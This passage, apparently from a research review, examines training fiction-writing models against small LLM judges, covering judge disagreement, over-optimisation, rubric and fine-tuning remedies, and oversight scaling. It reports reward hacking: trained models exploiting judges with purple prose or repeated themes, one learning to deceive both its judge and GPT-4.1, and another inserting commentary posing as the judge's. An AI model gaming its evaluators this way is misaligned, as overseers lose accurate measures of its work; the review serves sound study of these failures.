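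The judge marked down the overwriting on two criteria, favouring Gemini's story by one plus sign for avoiding verbosity and by two for avoiding poetic overload. But it favoured the overwritten story on the other seven criteria, including coherence and following the prompt, by three to five plus signs each, for a total of 28 to 3. In this case, EQ-Bench's safeguards against purple prose worked as designed, but the judge's preference for the same prose on every other criterion outweighed them. Adding criteria gives little protection if one showy feature raises most of the scores.

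The comments from Surge's experts agree with the small judge's ranking near the bottom, though the exact model versions may differ. The experts found Llama 4 Maverick verbose and generic, and the small judge ranks it 90th or 92nd. They thought GPT-5.2 struggled with creative tasks, and the judge ranks it 66th or 64th.

The small judge and the experts disagree more about strong writers. The small judge ranks Kimi K2 third, while the experts often found its creative writing strained, citing phrases such as "prognosticative pastry". It ranks Claude Opus 4.5, one of the experts' top three, only 22nd or 23rd. A judge ceiling would produce this pattern, but Kimi's later models may be better than K2. One expert called a Kimi K2.5 story creative and original, and the small judge ranks that model first in the per-prompt table.

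### Changing the judge

Judges can disagree about the order at the top of a leaderboard, which may give a developer less confidence in it. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) reports that on Arena-Hard, a test of chatbots, Gemini 2.5's win rate against a fixed opponent was 79.0% with one judge and 49.1% with another, which moved it from second place to eighth. The two win rates are about 236 Elo points apart, almost as much as the whole range of the small judge's pooled ranking.

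The published margins of error were only 2 to 2.5 percentage points, but they measure variation with the same judge and don't account for disagreement between judges. LLM Stats' catalogue page *Creative Writing v3* lists Arena-Hard's judges as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 itself, so a preference for its own answers could explain some of the gap. The test's 500 prompts cover software and mathematics as well as creative writing, so the effect on fiction alone could be larger or smaller.

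Judges don't always disagree this much. Kargi and Salinas had eight open models each judge about 25,000 comparisons between 55 chatbots, then compared the resulting rankings with those from public votes. The rank correlations ranged from 0.87 to 0.98. The small Gemma 4 E4B reached 0.93, while the much larger Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest, 0.87. When both the judge and the voter picked a winner, they agreed 72% to 78% of the time, so moderately accurate verdicts produced a good overall ranking, as the optimists predict from averaging.

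The distances between chatbots were less reliable, with average errors of 28 to 63 Elo points. The judges generally rated strong chatbots too high and weak ones too low, which exaggerated the gaps between them. Each judge scored both answers on six criteria from 1 to 10. The average scores of two chatbots from the top quarter of the human ranking typically differed by 0.61 points, compared with 1.54 points for one from the top quarter and one from the bottom. But the standard method counts any lead as a full win, so a narrow but consistent preference can look like a large difference in quality.

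Kargi and Salinas therefore use the Bradley–Terry formula to replace each win or loss with a probability based on the difference in scores. A narrow lead then counts for only slightly more than half a win. This reduced the average error to 17.9 points.

The method needs human votes on other chatbots, though not on the one being tested, to estimate how far the judge's ratings tend to differ from people's. Its error bounds are valid only if the new chatbot comes from the same population as those chatbots. A chatbot that writes better than any that people have yet rated would fall outside that population.

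## What happens when a writer is trained against a limited judge

A judge's mistakes do more harm in training than on a leaderboard, because training makes the writer's next stories resemble the ones that scored well. The writer can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates, so a flaw that once appeared in a few stories can spread to nearly all of them.

### An equal judge, with and without an expert's help

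Ye and Benton used Qwen3-8B as both writer and judge in their fiction experiment. They wanted to know how much of Claude Opus 4.1's judgment they could pass on to the small judge while having Opus grade as few stories as possible.

The 39-point gain from training directly on Opus's scores took roughly 150,000 graded stories, judging by how much less grading the other methods reportedly needed. Ye and Benton stopped this run early because the stories were becoming too alike, so the 100% mark partly reflects how much sameness they decided to accept.

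The unaided judge recovered 8% of that gap. Its scores initially correlated positively with Opus's, which is why the writer improved at all before over-optimisation set in. Ye and Benton also tried using Opus's feedback to revise the writer's instructions instead of changing its parameters, but its stories didn't improve.

#### Rubrics

The cheapest way to improve the judge was to give it better instructions. Ye and Benton did this in a loop:

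1. The writer produces new stories, and Opus critiques and scores them.
2. Opus compares its assessments of ten stories with the small judge's and writes a rubric that explains what to look for and how to award points. It drafts 20 rubrics in this way.
3. The small judge tries each rubric on 800 stories. The three rubrics that bring its scores closest to Opus's go into use together.
4. The writer trains for 50 steps. The judge grades each story six times, and the average becomes the reward.
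5. Opus grades another 100 stories. If its scores have held up, training continues. If they have clearly fallen, the loop starts again.

This recovered up to 35% of the gap with about 3,000 graded stories, a fiftieth of the number needed for direct training. Most of those grades were used to choose between rubrics and check for over-optimisation, since writing a rubric took only ten.

New rubrics barely raised Opus's scores after the first revision, and the judge soon gave almost every story a high mark. Ye and Benton suspect that a judge becomes harder to correct with instructions once a writer has trained against it.

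Showing the judge five of Opus's complete assessments worked less well than giving it a rubric. The judge's scores could match Opus's well at the start, but the writer over-optimised against the judge sooner. Examples chosen separately for each story topic did better, recovering about 35% of the gap with 5,000 graded stories. In one such run, Opus's scores dropped sharply around step 700 because the stories became extremely long and switched between languages.

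#### Fine-tuning the judge

Fine-tuning, which changes the judge's parameters, worked much better. Ye and Benton trained the small judge to reproduce Opus's critiques and scores, then updated it every few hundred steps on the writer's latest stories.

| How the small judge learned from Opus | Stories Opus graded | Gap recovered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unaided | Only to decide when to stop | 8% |
| Rubrics | About 3,000 | Up to 35% |
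| Examples for each topic | About 5,000 | About 35% |
| Fine-tuning, smallest version | 3,000, then 1,500 per update | About 80% |
| Fine-tuning, middle version | 9,000, then 4,500 per update | About 80% |
| Fine-tuning, largest version | 20,000, then 10,000 per update | 100% |

The smallest version used up to 20 times fewer graded stories than direct training, and the largest used three times fewer. But fine-tuning on too few assessments made the judge agree with Opus less than it had before.

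The judge started as the same model in every row, so its size can't explain why it recovered 8% of the gap in one case and all of it in another. The results differed because of how much the judge had learned about Opus's taste. This counts against the idea that a small model has a fixed limit as a judge, at least for stories of this quality. But it doesn't show that a developer can do without a strong judge, because even the smallest version needed thousands of a strong judge's assessments.

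The form of those assessments also seems to matter. Ye and Benton trained another judge on as many stories as the largest version, but gave it only Opus's scores. Each update brought the judge back into line with Opus, but within 200 steps the writer had over-optimised against it and the two judges disagreed again. A judge that learned from Opus's critiques without the scores did as well as one that learned from both. This would help if the expert were a person, who may find it easier to comment on a story than to score hundreds of them consistently out of 100.

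The comparison doesn't prove that the critiques made the difference. The judge trained on scores also gave its verdicts as bare numbers, whereas the others wrote an assessment first. Either its training or its output format could explain its failure.

#### Why the updates were necessary

Ye and Benton also restarted training with the original writer, using the judges from different stages of the fine-tuning experiment. The earliest judge, which had learned only from the original writer's stories, didn't recover the whole gap, but judges that had also learned from later stories did.

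All these judges agreed with Opus about equally well on the original writer's stories. Differences appeared only after several hundred steps of training. A developer who tested the judges at the start would have had no reason to choose one over another, which is a serious problem for anyone who selects a judge by benchmark accuracy.

#### Equal judges in other fields

An unaided judge can do better outside fiction. In a parallel experiment, Ye and Benton had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 write and judge plans for AI safety experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The unaided judge recovered 39% of the gap and rubrics recovered about 35%, while fine-tuning recovered all of it with a tenth as many expert grades as direct training. It isn't clear whether the unaided judge did better because the task was different or because Haiku is more capable than Qwen3-8B.

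*Grad2Reward* (2026) reports an even more favourable case, in which a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to answer medical and scientific questions by judging its own answers. The method extracts more detailed feedback from each verdict, and the model did almost as well as when models with 7 to 30 billion parameters did the judging. A judge only as capable as the model it trains can therefore succeed, and the difficulty of judging fiction may partly explain Qwen3-8B's poor result.

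Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and runs that differed only in their random starting point gave noticeably different results. The large differences in the table are probably real, but the small ones may be due to chance.

### Why a useful judge stops being useful

Ye and Benton's covariance result explains why even a mediocre judge can improve a writer at first. To derive it, take a single prompt, and let π(y) be the probability that the writer produces story y. If R(y) is the reference standard's score for that story, then the writer's average score is

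average = Σ π(y) × R(y)

summed over all possible stories. Training changes the probabilities but not the scores, so

change in average = Σ Δπ(y) × R(y)

Now assume that a small training step changes each story's probability in proportion to its current probability and to A(y), the advantage the judge gives it:

Δπ(y) ≈ η × π(y) × A(y)

where η is the size of the step. Substituting this into the previous line gives

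change in average ≈ η × Σ π(y) × A(y) × R(y)

The sum is the average product of the judge's advantage and the reference score. Advantages have a mean of 0 and, in the usual version of the algorithm, a standard deviation of 1. The expression therefore simplifies to

change in average ≈ η × ρ × σ

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's and the reference standard's scores for that prompt, and σ is the standard deviation of the reference scores.

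For example, suppose the writer is equally likely to produce any of four stories, which Opus scores 60, 50, 40 and 30. The judge gives the stories scored 60 and 40 an advantage of +1 and the other two −1. With η at 0.1, the probability of each favoured story rises from 25% to 27.5%, and that of each other story falls to 22.5%. Opus's average score rises from 45 to 45.5, even though the judge ranked the 40 above the 50. If the judge had favoured the 50 and the 40 instead, the correlation would have been zero and the average would have stayed at 45.

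The formula also shows that progress slows when the stories become more alike. If σ halves, the gain halves, even if the judge is as accurate as before.

#### How the correlation falls

The formula applies only to the next step, but Ye and Benton found that the correlation fell during training and tended to fall fastest with the judges that were easiest to exploit.

One reason is that training uses up the differences on which the judge and the expert agree. Suppose that stories vary independently in coherence and ornament. The judge rewards both equally, while the expert rewards coherence and dislikes ornament just as much. The correlation between their scores is then

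ρ = (variance of coherence − variance of ornament) / (variance of coherence + variance of ornament)

At the start, many stories make little sense, so coherence might have a variance of 4 and ornament a variance of 1. The correlation is 0.6, and training improves the stories. Once nearly all of them are coherent, the variance of coherence might fall to 0.5. The correlation is then −0.33, so further training makes the stories worse. The judge's taste hasn't changed, but differences in its scores now come mostly from ornament because the writer's stories vary less in coherence.

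Training can also push a model toward answers that its judge wrongly accepts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this on medical and scientific questions, where a judge checked each answer against a list of requirements. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the requirements that the judge counted as newly met. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of these that three leading models all rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. A stronger judge made fewer such mistakes, and their share didn't grow.

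Some of the decline in correlation may come from noise of 4 to 5 points in Opus's scores. If the real differences between a writer's drafts have a standard deviation of 10 points, this noise reduces the measured correlation by about 9%. If training narrows that standard deviation to 3 points, the same noise reduces it by about 45%. A judge could therefore appear to get worse when it had not. But noise can't explain why Opus's average scores later fell.

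#### When the correlation stays positive

A writer can get worse even while its judge's scores still correlate with quality. Ye and Benton saw this in later rounds of the rubric experiment. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found the same pattern in simulated tasks such as traffic control. The correlation in those tasks was lower after training than early on, but negative in only one of the four environments tested.

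The explanation is probably the assumption that a training step adjusts each story's probability separately. But all of a writer's stories come from the same parameters, so rewarding a slightly longer story can make every story longer. Ye and Benton note that quality can collapse suddenly when stories become incoherent or far too long. Around step 560 of one run, their estimate correctly predicted that Opus's scores would fall but greatly underestimated how far.

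Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved how much improvement a correlation can guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality on the original writer's texts. If gains are measured in standard deviations of those texts' scores, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [judge's gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here χ² measures how much the writer has changed since the start of training. Each of the trained writer's texts has a ratio, its probability now divided by its probability at the start, and χ² is the average of these ratios minus 1.

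Suppose r is 0.6. If χ² is 1 and the judge's scores have risen by 0.9 standard deviations, true quality must have risen by at least 0.17. If χ² is 4 and the judge's scores have risen by 1.5, true quality may have fallen by as much as 0.17, even though the scores rose more than in the first case.

For a whole story, the guarantee disappears after very little training. A 1,000-word story contains roughly 1,300 tokens, or word fragments. If training makes each token 1% likelier, these increases multiply, and the story becomes about 400,000 times likelier. The theorem explains why a good correlation at the start offers little protection, but it can't be used to certify a training run on fiction.

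One possible remedy is to penalise the writer for moving too far from its original behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues tried this on a language model, with a small reward model as the judge and a larger one as the reference standard. Without a penalty, training cut the reference score from 16.4 to 9.2. With a penalty based on χ² divergence, the score rose to 16.9, and with the more usual penalty, based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, it rose to 16.8. These results use the best penalty strength, which a developer would need the reference standard to find. Even then, the penalties mostly prevented damage and improved the score only slightly.

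#### Knowing when to stop

If training helps at first and then does harm, a developer can't use the judge's scores to decide when to stop, because they keep rising after the harm begins. Monitoring the correlation between those scores and expert grades gives some warning, but Ye and Benton found that a clean measurement takes about 1,000 expert grades.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no expert. The model writes answers with the list of requirements in view, and a program then calculates how probable those answers would be if the model had not seen the list. As the model absorbs the requirements, this probability gets closer to the probability with the list in view. In all four of their training runs, the measure peaked within 100 steps of the point where the three leading models gave their highest scores, whereas the judge's scores were highest at or near the end.

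The method might work with a rubric for fiction, but it could only show whether the writer had learned the rubric, which might be incomplete. In the same study, leading models that used the list preferred the trained model's answers, while models that judged overall quality without it preferred the original model's. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable judges, reports that they did so on 78.4% of prompts, even though a strong judge had supervised the training.

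### A smaller judge and a larger writer

Ye and Benton's judge was as strong as the writer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the situation that worries sceptics, in which the judge is weaker. The writer was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a recent model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active at a time. The judge was LitBench's reward model, which has 8 billion parameters and is based on an older and generally weaker model. It is one of the best small judges of fiction by pairwise accuracy.

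The writer trained for 200 steps on LitBench's prompts, producing 16 stories for each of 32 prompts at every step. The judge's scores rose throughout, but the writer's score on the reference standard, EQ-Bench's creative-writing test, peaked at 58.9 and fell to 54.8 by the end.

By then, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The judge was trained on votes from r/WritingPrompts, a forum where space adventures may well have been popular. The writer also named the forum more often in its private reasoning, which the judge never saw. The share of its notes that did so rose from 1% to 59%, although the prompts didn't mention the forum.

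Pairwise accuracy can't measure this failure. A reader might reasonably prefer a space adventure to another story on the same prompt, and the judge would be right to predict it. The problem appears only when someone reads several hundred stories and finds they are all space adventures. Because the judge reads each story separately, it could push a writer towards monotony even if it predicted readers' choices perfectly.

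#### Adding penalties during training

Baldo and colleagues' remedy is to have a stronger model look for such habits while the writer trains. Every five steps, GLM 5.2, a large open model, reads 32 recent stories, along with the judge's scores. It looks for habits that the judge seems to be rewarding and describes at most one new habit to penalise. A third model then checks every new story for all the habits on the list, and the reward becomes

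reward = judge's score − 0.5 × number of penalised habits in the story

The system drops a penalty when the sampled stories no longer show the habit. With this system, the writer reached 62.1 on EQ-Bench and finished at 60.5, above the 54.8 without penalties. Late in training, the judge gave it a lower average score than the writer trained without penalties, 10.9 compared with 12.2, so a higher score from this judge went with worse writing.

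Training on the small judge's scores produced a better writer once the penalties blocked the most obvious exploits, so the judge was evidently still useful. But GLM 5.2 is far larger than the judge, so the experiment doesn't show that a weak judge can correct itself. EQ-Bench also relies on a model's verdicts.

In a parallel experiment on counselling conversations, Baldo and colleagues found that teaching the judge about the habits didn't fix it permanently. They added about 15,000 new examples to the judge's original 30,000. Each new example paired a good reply with one that showed a penalised habit. The new judge's accuracy on its test set was almost unchanged, at 78.6% compared with 78.5%. A model trained against the new judge over-optimised again, mostly through different habits.

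### Training that fools the reference standard too

In the experiments so far, the problem showed up because the reference standard gave lower scores while the judge gave higher ones. This check works only if the reference standard is harder to fool than the judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a case where the reference standard was no harder to fool.

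The reference standard was gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI. Judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned from it to score responses from 0 to 9. Some learned to give a score immediately, while others learned to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's reasoning first. Three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters then trained against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. The prompts covered a wide range of everyday requests, so the experiment did not test fiction specifically.

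Before training began, the two kinds of judge looked about equally good. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with gpt-oss-120b and 0 is chance, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning reached 87.8. Judges with reasoning reached 85.9 with 4 billion parameters and 89.3 with 8 billion. In training, however, the results were very different:

| Judge | Agreement before training | gpt-oss-120b's view of the trained models |
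|---|---:|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Improved, then deteriorated badly |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Deteriorated in a similar way |
| 4B, learned gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept improving |
| 8B, learned gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept improving |
| 4B, developed its own reasoning | 85.1 | Deteriorated |
| 8B, developed its own reasoning | 86.0 | Deteriorated |

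Every model trained against a judge without reasoning ended up over-optimised. Larger judges of this kind raised the peak and delayed the decline that followed, but didn't prevent it. Penalising the trained model for moving away from its starting point didn't help at any of the four strengths tested, which is less encouraging than Laidlaw and colleagues' result.

The model gpt-oss-120b wrote a separate rubric for each request. The rubrics helped the 14-billion-parameter judge most when it had no other training, raising its agreement from 41.7 to 60.9. After fine-tuning, the judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, but the models it trained still deteriorated. A developer choosing by agreement score would have picked this judge over the 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning.

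*Checking the Checkers* mentions a similar mismatch elsewhere, in which a judge that worked through a checklist trained better models than specialised reward models did, even though it was less accurate on a standard benchmark.

#### How much reasoning the judge needs

Liu and colleagues also varied the length of the reasoning that 8-billion-parameter judges learned to produce. Agreement rose from 79.9 with an average of 43 tokens to 86.0 with 200 and 89.3 with 982. Models trained against the judge with the shortest reasoning over-optimised most severely. Those trained against the medium-length judge were better when graded by gpt-oss-120b, but on average still worse than those trained against the judge with the longest reasoning.

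The source of the reasoning mattered as well as its length. The two 4-billion-parameter judges had almost the same agreement score, but models kept improving by gpt-oss-120b's standards only when trained against the judge that had learned gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Models trained against an off-the-shelf Qwen3-4B improved only slightly, even when its reasoning was switched on.

#### An improvement that wasn't real

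The results up to this point seem to support using weak judges. Llama 3.1 8B was trained against a judge half its size, with 4 billion parameters, and earned increasingly high scores from the much larger model used as the reference standard. The scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply.

Liu and colleagues read roughly 100 of the model's responses and found that it had learned to deceive the judge, using the same strategy in all of them. The responses were not good answers to the requests, but gpt-oss-120b gave them high marks. Liu and colleagues revised the judge's instructions several times to counter the strategy, without success.

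The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses to 250 prompts with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The small Llama model trained to please its judge scored 89.6%, ahead of DeepSeek R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). Among the established models, only OpenAI's o3 scored higher. A second Llama model, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8%.

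The same model scored 39.1% on Arena-Hard's technical prompts, so the strategy worked much better on creative writing, possibly because a technical answer gives the judge something definite to check. But the model trained on pairwise verdicts scored 86.2% on the technical prompts, which suggests that having checkable answers offers only limited protection. The other two models trained in the study didn't reach the same level on Arena-Hard, so the outcome is not inevitable.

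*Checking the Checkers* interprets the result as a failure that moved from the small judge to the reference standard. Reasoning had made the small judge harder to exploit in the usual ways, so the strategy that eventually succeeded fooled both. The small judge's training may have contributed, because it had learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b and may have learned the same weaknesses. Anything that fooled one judge would then be likely to fool the other. That would also explain why judges that developed their own reasoning didn't produce the same apparent success.

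Ye and Benton's fine-tuned judge also learned to imitate the reference standard, Opus, and Opus alone measured how much of the gap it recovered. Nothing in their account suggests deception, and they looked at the stories closely enough to notice when these were becoming too alike. But some of the 80% to 100% recovery in their best results could still reflect features that Opus overrates and taught the small judge to overrate. Human readers would be a better check on this than scores from another model, which would be weak evidence, as GPT-4.1's mistake on Arena-Hard shows.

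### What human readers noticed

None of the experiments with an equal or smaller judge asked readers to compare the trained writer's stories with those it wrote before training. Rajendhran and colleagues made this comparison, but their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was much more capable than the 9-billion-parameter writer. Two readers rated texts for 60 prompts without knowing which model had written them. The trained writer won 67.5% of comparisons with its original version, counting ties as half, and 51.2% against a model three times its size. With so few texts, the true figure for the first comparison could be anywhere from 55% to 80%. The two readers also agreed only moderately.

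Most of the improvement seems to have come from the judge's verdicts rather than the human-written stories that Rajendhran and colleagues added to the training. When GPT-5.4 scored the results, training without those stories raised the writer's score from 18.5 to 49.7, compared with 52.1 for the full method. Training the writer only to imitate the human stories produced a score of −60.6. Stories by the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 48.5, so the writer slightly surpassed its judge on this measure, although the scoring used the same rubric as the training.

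Rajendhran and colleagues had to keep models from exploiting that rubric. Shorter stories could score too highly because they had fewer sentences to criticise, so the researchers reduced the reward for brevity. Models trained to score well on the rubric's positive qualities also wrote purple prose, so the researchers added a penalty for overwrought language.

The penalty didn't entirely work. The two readers praised the trained writer's voice and atmosphere, but they often found its language heavy, full of jargon or trying too hard. They also noticed contradictory details and transitions that made no sense. One reader called a story about a hacker on a first date "really interesting and well handled" but complained of "logical incoherence throughout". These problems remained even though Gemini 3 Flash had scored stories for both coherence and overwriting at every step of training.

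## Whether the gap or the judge's own accuracy sets the limit

Ye and Benton's small judge became far more useful after learning from Opus, and Liu and colleagues' judges of equal size produced very different results. These findings suggest a third view, the accuracy view, which holds that a judge's accuracy on the texts the writer is producing matters more than whether the judge is weaker than the writer. The rival gap view holds that the capability gap between writer and judge itself causes the trouble, because a stronger writer is better at finding the judge's mistakes.

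The two views usually predict the same outcome, because weaker judges tend to be less accurate. They differ when a developer switches to a stronger writer and the judge assesses the new texts as accurately as the old ones. The gap view predicts that the new writer will exploit the judge faster than the old one did, while the accuracy view predicts no change.

### Evidence for the gap view

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that exploitation of a model judge "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". Their experiment used competition-style mathematics, so the writer (the policy) produced solutions rather than stories. The writer was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The writer started slightly below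 that accuracy and soon passed it. The judge assessed each solution eight times without seeing the correct answer, and the writer's reward was the share of favourable verdicts.

The writer's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its rewards kept rising. One way it exploited the judge was to add commentary that appeared to come from the judge. About 90% of its solutions included this commentary by the time training was 30% complete. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, the writer exploited it sooner.

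That result fits the accuracy view as well as it fits the gap view, because the weakened judge was also less accurate. Another part of the experiment favours the accuracy view. When a second copy of the writer criticised each solution before the verdict, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The writer's accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed close to that level, compared with 77.3% for training on correct answers. The writer and the judge were the same models as before, so a difference in their capabilities can't explain the improvement. However, training with a critic also used a lower learning rate, which may have delayed some of the exploitation.

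#### An Elo model of oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, express the gap view mathematically. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and the system it oversees. Each player has a general Elo rating, g, and a separate rating for the game, which depends on g in three stages:

- Below a threshold g₁, the game rating is flat, because the model is too weak to play the game properly.
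- Between g₁ and a second threshold g₂, the game rating rises in a straight line.
- Above g₂, it is flat again, because the model already plays as well as the game allows.

They tested this shape on a simple game in which players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who always leaves the count at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can't lose. Once a model has discovered this strategy, greater intelligence doesn't help it play better.

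The usual Elo formula then gives the overseer's chances:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((system's game rating − overseer's game rating) / 400))

Suppose, for simplicity, that both players follow the same curve, which rises by one point for each point of general Elo between 1,000 and 1,400. An overseer with a general Elo of 1,000 that faces a system at 1,200 is 200 points behind in the game and wins 24% of the time. An overseer at 1,500 that faces a system at 1,700 has the same 200-point gap in general Elo but wins 50% of the time, because both have reached the upper plateau.

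So even in this model, general capability affects the outcome only where it improves skill at the particular task. Nobody has measured where the thresholds would be for judging fiction, or whether there is an upper plateau.

### Varying the writer and the judge separately

A weaker judge widens the gap and is usually less accurate as well, so changing only the judge can't separate the two views. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) therefore uses a crossed design, which trains more than one writer against the same judges. In some pairings, the judge is then further ahead of its writer but less accurate than the judge in another pairing. The gap view and the accuracy view make opposite predictions about which judge will hold up better.

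Wang's two writers were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on school math word problems. The eight judges came from three model families and had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The study used 12 pairings of writer and judge. The judges saw each problem and the writer's solution but not the correct answer.

Wang measured each judge's accuracy before training as the chance that it would score a random correct solution above a random wrong one. A judge that guesses would get 0.5. The judge's lead over the writer was

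judge's lead = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(w / (1 − w))

where a is the judge's accuracy and w is the share of problems the writer solves. To measure the depth of exploitation, Wang tracked how many wrong solutions the judge accepted:

fooled fraction = (share accepted now − share accepted at the start) / (1 − share accepted at the start)

A Qwen judge with 7 billion parameters accepted 16% of the smaller writer's wrong solutions at the start of training and 47% late in training. Its fooled fraction was 0.37, meaning that it came to accept about a third of the wrong solutions it would once have rejected. Most of the solutions that fooled the judges were fluent but simply wrong. In one, the writer added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

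Wang planned two comparisons before running the experiments that completed them:

| Comparison | Writer | Judge | Judge's lead | Judge's accuracy | Steps until half fooled | Late fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 0.5B | 3B | 2.40 | 0.84 | 26 | 0.82 |
| First | 1.5B | 7B | 1.49 | 0.87 | 90 | 0.41 |
| Second | 0.5B | 1.5B | 1.76 | 0.74 | 19 | 0.98 |
| Second | 1.5B | 3B | 0.99 | 0.81 | 37 | 0.65 |

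Both times, the judge with the larger lead failed sooner and more completely than the more accurate judge. If the gap set the limit, it should have lasted at least as long.

Across all 12 pairings, the judge's accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the late fooled fraction, so more accurate judges were generally fooled less. The judge's lead had a weaker correlation with it, −0.30. But the first figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.94 to −0.14, and Wang concludes that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two views formally. Having only two writers makes this harder, because for any one writer the judge's lead is its accuracy on a different scale minus a constant. The two measures can therefore rank pairings differently only when the writers differ.

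#### What the pairings leave open

Accuracy before training was also an imperfect guide to how often a judge was fooled later. Llama and OLMo judges of similar size started with accuracies of 0.84 and 0.83 on the smaller writer's solutions, but their late fooled fractions were 0.67 and 0.85. Judges that make equally many mistakes at the start can still differ in how easily a writer learns to cause more.

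Only one judge was smaller than its writer, with 0.6 billion parameters to the writer's 1.5 billion. Late in training it accepted 99% of the wrong solutions, but a judge the same size as the writer accepted 98%, so the smaller one had almost no room to do worse. The smaller judge was also nearly as good at the task, solving 58.5% of the problems itself compared with the writer's 61%. The result therefore provides little evidence about judges far less capable than their writers, the case that worries sceptics most.

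The experiment also measured how much harm the judges allowed rather than how much they could help. No pairing raised the writer's average accuracy on held-out problems by more than 4 percentage points, and accuracy fell sharply with the weakest judges. Training on correct answers raised the larger writer's accuracy by 5.4 points.

Wang's review of earlier work on stronger writers finds mixed results. Gao and colleagues found that a writer with 6 billion parameters over-optimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion, which counts against the gap view. But *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* found that more capable agents can exploit a flawed reward more, sometimes abruptly once they pass a threshold. Gao and colleagues' comparison can't rule out such a threshold because both writers were small.

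### Different sizes of judge and writer in fiction

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) varied both the reward model and the writer in creative writing. Wang cites a 2025 version, which the conference ICLR did not accept, as finding that the reward model's size mattered most. The October 2026 version supports a weaker conclusion.

All the models came from the Qwen3 family. The writers had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and the judges 0.6 to 14 billion. The reference standard was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 21,000 of LitBench's story pairs. It agreed with Reddit's votes on 79% of held-out pairs, and the smaller judges were trained on its choices. During training, the writer produced two stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and the algorithm made the writer more likely to produce similar stories. The reference standard then compared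 stories from different runs to give each writer an Elo rating.

Some judges named the winner immediately, while others reasoned first. These are the averages of each run's five best ratings:

| Writer | Judge | Judge answers immediately | Judge reasons first |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 4B | 8B | 1513 | 1488 |
| 4B | 14B | 1630 | 1437 |
| 8B | 4B | 1645 | 1402 |

With judges that answered immediately, increasing the judge's size helped even when it already matched the writer's. A 4B writer reached a rating of 1467 with a 4B judge and 1630 with a 14B judge. But the highest rating went to an 8B writer with a 4B judge. Across 16 runs with these judges, doubling the writer's size was associated with a gain of 176 points, and doubling the judge's size with a gain of 136. Larger writers presumably start out better, so their higher ratings don't show that they learned more from the judge.

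The results fit the gap view better when the judges reasoned before answering. With a 4B judge that did so, the two smallest writers reached their best ratings near the end of training, at around step 460. The 4B writer peaked at about step 320 and the 8B writer at about step 130, as one would expect if stronger writers find a judge's weaknesses sooner. But with a 4B judge that answered immediately, the 8B writer was still near its best at step 450. The size gap was the same in both cases, so something else about the judge determined whether the stronger writer over-optimised early.

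#### Which accuracy matters

Accuracy on a fixed test doesn't explain the difference either. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate at every size on pairs of human-written stories, yet judges that answered immediately trained the higher-rated writer in seven of eight matched comparisons. More training raised one 4B judge's accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3%, but the earlier version trained a better writer.

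These results fit the accuracy view only if "accuracy" means the judge's accuracy on the stories the writer is producing at that point in training. Raychev and colleagues had no reliable measure of this, so their experiment doesn't test the view directly.

The reference standard may also have affected the ranking, because it answered without reasoning, like the judges that did best, and might share some of their quirks. A different Qwen model with 235 billion parameters compared the best stories from two of the matched comparisons. In 42 of 80 pairs, it preferred the writer whose judge answered immediately, which is close to a tie. The results are still compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, whose reasoning judges also led to over-optimisation when those judges had developed their own reasoning.

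A 4B writer reached a peak rating of 961 with a trained 4B judge that answered immediately, and 476 with the same judge untrained. (These ratings are on a separate scale from those in the table.) Because neither model's size changed, this is the most direct support from fiction for the view that the judge's own accuracy sets the limit, although the trained judge had learned its preferences from the model that assigned the ratings.

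No human readers assessed the stories. In the run with a 4B writer and a 4B judge that answered immediately, 94% of the stories from the writer's best-rated point began with the same line. Human readers would probably have noticed this repetition, which the ratings did not reflect.

### What a stronger judge achieves

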